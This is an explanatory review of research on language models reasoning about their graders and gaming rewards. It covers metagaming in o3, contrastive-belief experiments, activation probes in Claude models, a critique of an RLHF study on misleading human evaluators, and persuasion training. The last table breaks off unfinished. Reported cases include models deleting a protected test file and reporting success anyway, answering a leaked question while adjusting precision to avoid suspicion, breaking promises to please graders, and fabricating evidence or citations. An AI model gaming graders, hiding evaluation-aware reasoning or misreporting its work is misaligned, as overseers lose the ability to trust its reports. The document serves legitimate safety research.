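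## Whether models reason about who grades them

Reinforcement learning can make a model reason more about how its work will be scored, even if nobody has trained it on documents about exploiting rewards. Researchers reported this in 2026 in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In this work, the grader that scores an output is nearly always a program or an AI judge, not a person.

### Counting what o3 wrote about graders

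Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so researchers can search that text for remarks about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for OpenAI's o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They compared checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) from part of the reinforcement learning that built up o3's capabilities, before any safety training.

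The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for a report to a regulator, the model may reason about which keywords an automatic scorer will check for. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

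An automatic monitor flagged samples whose reasoning contained metagaming. The share of flagged samples rose during training, both on tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend (alignment tests) and on hard engineering tasks. A narrower category covered remarks that the task looks like an alignment test. The share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the model had not trained on such tests, and stayed at zero on engineering tasks.

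Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming. In a test that puts the model under pressure to falsify safety records, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives mattered more, as another test showed. Its prompt warned that a high score on some questions would block the model's release, giving the model a reason to do badly on purpose. Over training, the model talked much more about being evaluated in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block release. The increase was therefore not just a general habit of mentioning tests, which would have appeared in both versions.

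OpenAI's version of the post adds that the model became no better at telling test transcripts from real ones when asked afterwards. Training therefore seems to have changed how often the model thought about evaluation more than how well it could recognise it. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to graders outside the story, and the researchers noticed this only by reading many transcripts themselves.

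The model's behaviour did not consistently change as it talked more about graders. In a test of power-seeking, it considered a growing range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of bad behaviour ended close to where it had started. The rate of successful cheating in the training tasks stayed very low throughout.

The later safety training had uneven effects. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3% in the released o3. In the test that rewarded doing badly, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and bad behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and bad behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become honest in that test for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

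Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Human reviewers checked automatically flagged cases and confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The two samples came from different models, so the rates are not comparable.

### Changing what a model believes

A model can mention a grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have occurred without written reasoning about graders.

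They therefore measured whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a harmless feature of computer code, such as whether text appears in single or double quotation marks.
2. Describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards one style and another party prefers the opposite. The other party is the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law.
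3. Have a language model expand each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
4. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants single quotes and the other party wants double quotes, and train a second copy on the reverse.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use single quotes.

If the first copy uses single quotes 75% of the time and the second 25%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero means that both parties have equal influence, and a negative gap means that the other party has more influence than the grader.

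The researchers averaged results across features using log-odds instead of percentages, because a model that already uses a style almost all the time can't use it much more. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 58% counts as 0.3 and a rise from 90% to 98% counts as 1.7.

The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models behave, so a model cannot produce the result by imitating behavior described in them. Hu and colleagues' documents did describe the model's own behavior.

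The method needs two parties with opposite wishes because models otherwise tend to assume that the parties agree. In early trials, the researchers used a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which only EU law favoured a particular style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style.

Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would be simpler, and it sometimes produces striking results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy test in which a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of text showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But the researchers picked this example for its clarity, and models often suspect such prompts. GPT-5.5 treated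 a similar conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well. Changes in the gap between versions of one model are therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap.

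### The growing pull of the grader

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the stage of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style features and every pairing of the four parties, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or EU law. The researchers put the probability of an increase above 99.9% in each case. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes. But the growth varied by task. On coding problems that included a moral dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader's gap over the users had increased was only 17%.

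Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by using a restricted tool, and could get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap (percentage points) |
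|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise more than nine times in ten, even though the documents that gave it this belief also described the leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern. The model's honesty had come to depend heavily on what it thought would score well. Developers who see such a model behave honestly in a test learn little about what it will do when it expects a different grader.

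Training that rewards cheating has a related effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap for one style feature from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, whose tendency to cheat was weaker. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why these models became more responsive to a grader's taste in code.

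### How far the measurement can be trusted

Late checkpoints might follow the grader more just because they remember the documents better. They did mention the documents' contents more often while working, although every checkpoint could recall them accurately when asked. The researchers therefore looked only at samples in which the model correctly recalled who wanted what. The gap still appeared to grow against all three other parties, with a probability of at least 99.7%. This check rests on little data, because on the ten sets of tasks added for o3, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples qualified.

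The evidence for other explanations is weaker. The gap grew even among samples with similar amounts of reasoning. Belief in the documents fell slightly between the early and late checkpoints, but by about the same amount for every party. Chance differences between copies look too small to explain the largest gaps. When the researchers trained a smaller model five times on reshuffled documents, using an earlier version of the method, its final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%.

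The main weakness is that the trend comes from one training run of one model, measured mostly on short tasks. The researchers also revised their documents and training settings extensively before the method worked reliably. If they found no gap in a new model, they could not tell whether the model was indifferent to graders or the documents had failed.

The experiment also does not establish that o3 valued reward for its own sake. A model that follows the grader to avoid retraining would produce the same gap. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser requires a choice between the task and the reward, but most of the tests did not force one, since code works equally well with either kind of quotation mark.

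### Grader awareness inside the network

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in its models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. One tool translates activations into short descriptions in ordinary language, but it can invent details. A description that mentions a grader shows only that the model associates its situation with grading, and that association may not affect what the model does.

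Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) calls unwritten reasoning about graders rare and presents two cases from training. In one, the model used a method that its instructions ruled out and labelled its work as compliant. In the other, it deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model's text did not mention grading in either case, but the tool's descriptions of its unwritten reasoning did. In the second case, they referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The prompt in that case had mentioned reward, so the model did not have to guess that its work would be scored. The researchers did not test whether these thoughts affected the model's behavior.

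Højmark and colleagues cite a result for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic judges in the model's *System Card* (2026) that awareness of graders and of evaluations had "only modest behavioral effects", but considers both trends worth watching.

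The most detailed results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June. The researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model on coding tasks used in training. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's text in each episode, translated the model's activations at those tokens into written descriptions, and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. They called this awareness "nominal" if the model only expected a grade and "exploitative" if it considered how to satisfy the grader.

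They checked the result with a second technique, which compares a model's activations with the pattern that appears when a prompt explicitly mentions grading. The two techniques gave broadly similar results. Grader awareness was concentrated in tasks where the company thought models were most likely to exploit an AI judge, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only in those tasks. According to a summary of the findings by Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of episodes in these tasks showed grader awareness, including 6% with exploitative awareness.

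Both kinds of awareness increased during training, though the increase was clearer for the nominal kind. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also flagged more episodes over time, but far fewer than the tool that read activations. Counts based on written reasoning, including those for o3, may therefore miss much of what a model represents about its grader.

Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affected the output. While the model worked, the researchers weakened the activation patterns linked to being graded. The model then presented fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct and declared less often that it had followed the user's instructions. The code changed little, but the reward that AI judges assign for behaviour fell.

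This experiment links awareness of a grader to mild habits that please the grader without clearly improving the work. The researchers saw no serious increase in bad behaviour when they weakened the patterns, but they did not test whether strengthening them would produce more cheating. They found little grader awareness in transcripts from the company's own use of the model, so some behaviour that graders encourage may not carry over fully from training to ordinary work.

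### Cause, accompaniment or echo

These results may mean that thinking about graders helps models score higher, so training reinforces it. In the experiment on Claude, weakening the relevant patterns lowered the reward, which supports this explanation. Højmark and colleagues support it less directly by showing that a model's beliefs about a grader guide its choices, which would raise its score whenever those beliefs are accurate.

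Thoughts about graders could also become more common just because they appear alongside something useful. Suppose a model mentions graders in 5% of its attempts, mostly when it also double-checks its work, and double-checking raises its success rate from 50% to 80%. The policy-gradient update makes everything the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely, so mentions of graders become more common along with double-checking, even though double-checked attempts would still succeed 80% of the time without them.

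Several findings fit this second reading. Mentions of graders rose in o3 while successful cheating stayed very low, and most of the awareness in Claude was nominal. When Anthropic's researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the habits that pleased graders became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly, so something else in the prompts must have been encouraging those habits.

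Models may instead talk about graders because they are imitating human writing about exams. Pretraining text contains many marking schemes, mock exams and programming contests with hidden tests, and a difficult, self-contained task resembles them. Some of o3's language was loose enough to fit this explanation. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and it used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. Hu and colleagues' experiment also showed that training on text about reward can make a model reason about it before any reinforcement learning.

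Echoing training text would explain where the ideas came from, but not why they became more common during reinforcement learning or why the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other. The most plausible account combines the readings. Models learn about grading from text, reinforcement learning makes them reason about it more often, and by late in training some of their behaviour depends on that reasoning.

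Researchers don't yet know how much reasoning about the grader contributes to higher scores. Weakening this reasoning in a trained model shows that the model has come to rely on it, but a model that never developed it might have reached the same score in another way, since training can find exploitable errors without it. To find out, they would have to suppress the relevant patterns throughout a training run and compare the final score with that of an ordinary run.

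### Automated graders and human raters

Almost none of this evidence concerns human raters. The grader in Højmark and colleagues' documents is an automatic process that scores code. The documents also describe what human users like, but those users don't assign the reward. When the late o3 checkpoint sided with the grader against users, it chose a program's approval over people's stated preferences, which is weak evidence of how it would treat people whose ratings trained it. Anthropic's most detailed measurements also cover coding tasks, and grader awareness was highest on the tasks where AI judges were most open to exploitation.

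The closest case to a model reasoning about a human rater is an incident with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the model accidentally came across the answer to its task after being told not to read the records that held it. It submitted the answer, adjusting how precise it looked to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues quote the model's worry that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". "Anyone" could be a person, but the model was worried about getting caught, not exploiting a known weakness in a rater's judgement.

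Models may reason about human raters less than about automatic graders. Coding tasks give clear signs of what will be rewarded, such as tests that must pass. Human raters differ from one another, and a chatbot rarely learns who they are. But pretraining teaches a model far more about people than about any particular grading program. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested and suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation.

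Researchers could test whether a chat model follows its raters' supposed taste over its developer's wishes by training two copies of it on different documents. In the first copy's documents, human annotators would reward confident answers and the developer would want cautious ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences would be reversed. If the first copy then answered more confidently than the second, the model would be following the raters' supposed taste.

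## The experiment on misleading human evaluators and its re-examination

The best-known experiment to test exploitation on human judges is by Wen and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained two small models with ordinary feedback methods and found that people then accepted many more of the models' wrong answers. Three other researchers later examined the code and found that in one of the two tasks the model had rarely received the information it needed to answer correctly.

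### The set-up

In the reading task, a model answers a question about a story from QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. It chooses between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one and writes an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS dataset.

Both models had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference programs. They then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards, two for reading and one for programming:

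- A task-specific reward model learned from about 8,500 human verdicts on answers and arguments, which an earlier study of AI debate had collected.
- A general reward model learned from about 38,700 votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programs, the reward was the two-test check that imitated how students test code.

To judge the results, the researchers hired 35 readers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. These evaluators were better motivated than most crowdworkers. The researchers had dropped applicants who were careless or agreed with everything, and they paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before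 or after feedback training, and none of them judged the same question twice.

### Where the extra approval went

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

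Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but approval rose, as it would if the model were exploiting the evaluators' predictable errors. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The first two rows show whether the extra approval went to right or wrong answers. Approval is the share of answers people accept, and the error rate is the share they misjudge, either by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. If correctness stays constant, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted changes by half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. For programs this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so practically all the extra approval went to programs that did not work. With the general reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points of extra approval. With the task-specific reward they account for 10.8 points,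 which is more than the whole increase, so people must also have accepted fewer right answers than before.

Error rates rose for 71% of the readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for both reading results) because only ten people took part. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

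### How wrong answers convinced people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but people found its inventions more convincing after training. In one example, the question was whether redirecting funds to open-access journals would improve publishing overall or increase publishers' funds. Before training, the model argued for the wrong answer in general terms. Afterwards, it produced what looked like quotations from the passage, which named economists and gave precise figures for the gain to the British economy. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics.

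Training also made the arguments more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending another, which alerted evaluators to the error. The trained model defended one answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

The trained model's programs passed the tests that people thought of. In one case, the original model's faulty program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict human tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded it for handling easy inputs, which are the ones people test. Its programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their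 tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had scored 99.3% at identifying flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, where guessing would score 50%. On the feedback-trained model, it did little better than guessing. The method may detect a model's representation of doing something bad. A model that has only gradually come to make convincing mistakes may not have such a representation.

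### The control run

To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding them only for choosing the right answer in the reading task and passing every test in the programming task. Evaluators then judged 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than under the flawed rewards.

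In the reading task, this reward gave no credit for a good argument. The explanations stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the answers were correct. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not make wrong answers persuasive. The control does not show whether the original rewards were flawed because of human haste or because of a fault in the experiment.

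### What the code revealed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR 2026 blog track), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the experiment explain much of the original result. They had set out to extend the study to feedback from AI judges. When they ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward, they reproduced the finding that reward rose during training while correctness fell somewhat. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases before any reinforcement learning.

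The cause appeared to be a setting that cut the model's input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average story. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version still had enough information to answer the question. It classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as insufficient. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so the estimate is probably close.

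The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could score how good an argument sounded but could not check whether a quotation was real. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper does not mention this. An appendix does leave the story out when it lists the task-specific reward model's input. But it also leaves the story out of the policy's input, and the policy did receive part of it, so a reader could not have worked out the set-up from the appendix.

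Human evaluators, by contrast, had access to the whole story. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of it in three minutes, or search it for the relevant passage.

### Repairing the experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story. Llama 2 cannot process texts that long, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also prompted the policy to reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. In a further run, they kept Llama-3.1-8B and the new prompts but went back to using shortened stories and withheld them from the reward model.

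| Run | Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy | Reward up while accuracy falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, original prompts | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Repaired | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Complete for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| Cuts restored | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Little better than chance | No |

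The difference between the last two rows is strong evidence that the missing text kept the model from learning to answer correctly. When the model and its scorer could both read the story, training made the model much more accurate.

If missing information alone caused the gaming, reintroducing the cuts should have brought it back, but the last row shows that it did not. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, and the critics did not test these separately. The prompts may have mattered because they describe a check that marks quotations as verified when they match the story word for word, which would make invented quotations much less useful. Chandna and colleagues conclude from the disappearance of the gaming that the original result is fragile. That is fair, but the disappearance also undercuts their claim that the gaming was "entirely due to" the missing information.

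Their definition of gaming is also narrower than the original claim. They looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues found approval rising while accuracy stayed about level. If reward rose in the last run while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy may still have learned to sound more convincing without being right more often, but only human evaluators could have shown whether it had.

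The repaired run leaves a similar gap, because even a more accurate model could make its remaining mistakes more persuasive. Suppose its wrong answers became as convincing as in the original experiment with the general reward, where the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. As accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers people accepted would fall from about 24 to about 20 in every 100 answers. People would be fooled less often overall, but each wrong answer would be much harder to catch.

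### What the critique did not test

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human study. They cite a tight academic budget, and each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which they expect to have the same problem because it was also never given the story.

The critics also did not rerun the programming experiment, but they inspected its code and found that between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input and had their endings cut off. The policy's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. If so, the poor readability was partly due to the settings and less to the evaluators' weaknesses. The token limit does not explain why wrong programs kept passing the evaluators' own tests. The critics said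 they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the programming result.

The programming result is therefore better supported than the reading result. Most descriptions were complete, and the reward, though lax, was based on running the code and matched the students' verdicts fairly well. But the result comes from only ten students and one small model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

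### The original team's answer

Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors consider the reward models' flaws part of the design, because people who judge long texts in a hurry also work with limited information. In a written reply, the authors added that they had never prompted or trained the model to deceive. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

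The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. A reward model without the story crudely imitates a rater who has no time to read it, though it exaggerates the rater's limitation, since a hurried rater can still look up a quotation. Cutting the policy's copy doesn't reflect any limitation of raters, because a rater's haste doesn't stop the policy from reading the story, and a developer who noticed the cut would fix it. The paper had also described its pipeline as standard, in contrast to experiments that use rewards designed to fail, but that description no longer fits the reading task.

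Nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the faults fixed, but the original finding remains influential. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, calls it the closest earlier result to a study of invented references.

### When a policy cannot be right

The reading experiment was faulty, but it still shows how a policy learns to sound right without getting better at finding the right answer. Its policy mostly could not determine the correct answer, and its scorer could not check it. Changing the choice from A to B did not raise the reward on average, so the policy could raise it only by making its argument more convincing.

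Improving either the policy's ability to find the answer or the scorer's ability to check it would help. If the policy can find the answer but the scorer cannot check it, true answers get more reward only when they happen to be easier to argue for. If the scorer can check the answer but the policy cannot find it, bluffing is no longer rewarded, and a policy that is allowed to decline to answer can learn to do so. The reading task required the policy to pick A or B, so admitting that the text did not settle the question could not have earned the reward for a correct choice.

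Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested what happens when a model is rewarded for admitting ignorance. They trained four models on maths problems, with answers checked automatically instead of by a human. In the standard version every problem had an answer, so saying "I don't know" never earned a point. In the other version they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the model for declining to answer those. All prompts included instructions for how to say "I don't know".

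| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Declines unanswerable maths problems | 2% | 90% |
| Declines unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Solves school maths problems | 90% | 85% |
| Solves competition problems (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

After standard training, all four models declined far fewer unanswerable questions than before. The remedy worked well for three of them, and it carried over from maths to factual questions. It somewhat reduced accuracy on answerable problems, and it hardly worked on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which went from declining 0% of the unanswerable maths problems to declining 1%. The models had learned from a reward that never gave credit for declining, and no rater was involved, so they had not learned to exploit anyone's weakness.

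Invented references are a more natural case, because a model that cannot supply a real source can easily write one that looks real. Naboulsi asked 900 questions about case law, science and medicine, with sources that were well known, obscure or nonexistent. Across twelve open models at various stages of training, the rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking explicitly for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, but not in the three original base models. A simple preference model based only on surface features, such as the number of citations, rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time.

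These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that fabrication would rise most where the incentive for it was strongest, and it did not. Alternatively, models trained to follow instructions may supply citations whenever someone asks for them. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

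### How often training looks like this

Large laboratories are unlikely to make the exact mistake in the reading experiment, because current models accept far longer texts than Llama 2 did and a policy that always answers B is easy to notice. But a policy can also lack an answer for ordinary reasons, such as when the question concerns an obscure fact or a recent event, or leaves out essential information.

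The experiment's conditions for raters are plausible. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a worker who rates Google's AI products and had to complete dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each, the same limit the student programmers had. In a survey of data workers by the American union CWA, more than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

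Some instructions to raters have discouraged checking. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that, under the guidelines for rating Google's earlier chatbot Bard, raters could base some verdicts on their current knowledge or a quick web search and did not need to do a rigorous fact check. One training example concerned the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 contractors rating Gemini lost the right to skip questions outside their expertise. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background receiving a specialised cardiology question.

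These reports do not prove that such verdicts were used as rewards in training. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google told the Guardian that its quality raters help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The human-preference data that Google trains on may come from other people working under better conditions.

Cases where the policy cannot answer correctly and the scorer cannot check the answer are therefore probably uncommon across training as a whole and concentrated in the hardest questions. Lyu and colleagues likewise saw policies exploit their AI judges only on hard problems. Chandna and colleagues accept that the underlying risk is plausible, especially for future models, but doubt that this experiment shows how large it is when models are trained on annotators' judgements. They agree that training on users' approval has led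 to misleading models in practice.

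## When training for persuasiveness lowers or raises accuracy

Unlike Wen and colleagues, some researchers have deliberately tried to make models persuasive, either by training them to change a judge's mind or by selecting their most convincing answers. In some of these experiments, models made more false claims as they became more persuasive, but in others, more persuasive models led judges to correct answers more often.

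### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In three studies with 76,977 British adults, participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a given position. The researchers then measured, in percentage points, how much more participants agreed with that position than people who had no such conversation. An AI fact-checker scored 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

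The researchers tried two ways of making the models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. The other was to use a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates, so the persuading model's weights did not change.

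| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with replies picked by the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Accuracy fell most with OpenAI's own update to GPT-4o, whose details the researchers could not see. Asking models to supply facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts.

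Models persuaded people mainly by making many claims, as in the later comparison with human persuaders. Across all conditions, conversations averaged 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, they averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 across all conditions.

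The false claims do not seem to have increased persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore did not discourage false claims.

### Training a prosecutor

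In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which puts stronger pressure on a model than picking the best of a dozen replies. They used 1,221 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. One model played the prosecutor and another the juror, with no defence lawyer to reply. The juror gave a probability of convicting after each of three turns. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

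After 100 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model playing a prosecutor shifted a juror who started at 10% by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 37 before training. The number of claims it fabricated rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

Unlike in the political study, inventing evidence was among the tactics most strongly associated with a persuaded juror. A prosecutor with a weak case and a fixed list of evidence may have more to gain from inventing facts than a model that can draw on the large body of writing about immigration. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not distinguish it from invented evidence.

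The prosecutor model sometimes failed to identify its own fabrications as false. Wei and colleagues took claims it had fabricated at various stages of training and had the model judge whether each was true. Later versions wrongly accepted the same claims more often than earlier ones. The training that made the model more convincing to the juror had also made it worse at recognising what was in the record.

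The language model that played the juror also audited the transcripts for fabrications, so it could identify invented evidence when that was its task. The prosecutor still gained by inventing evidence. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct. Teaching the prosecutor to detect fabrications did not reliably help on its own.

### Competition without rebuttal

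Competition does not necessarily keep persuasive writing honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the preferred versions. Harmful content, such as misrepresentation and disinformation, became more common in nine out of ten comparisons.

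Some of these increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The clearest exception to the increases was the other model's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The gain in persuasiveness also held with people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

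The two texts competed for the same audience, but neither could include corrections to the other. The audience also didn't see the product description or news article they were based on, so a false claim could win votes without any risk of exposure.

### Debate over a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. After three rounds, a judge who had not read the story chose between the answers. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

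| Judge | Accuracy without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
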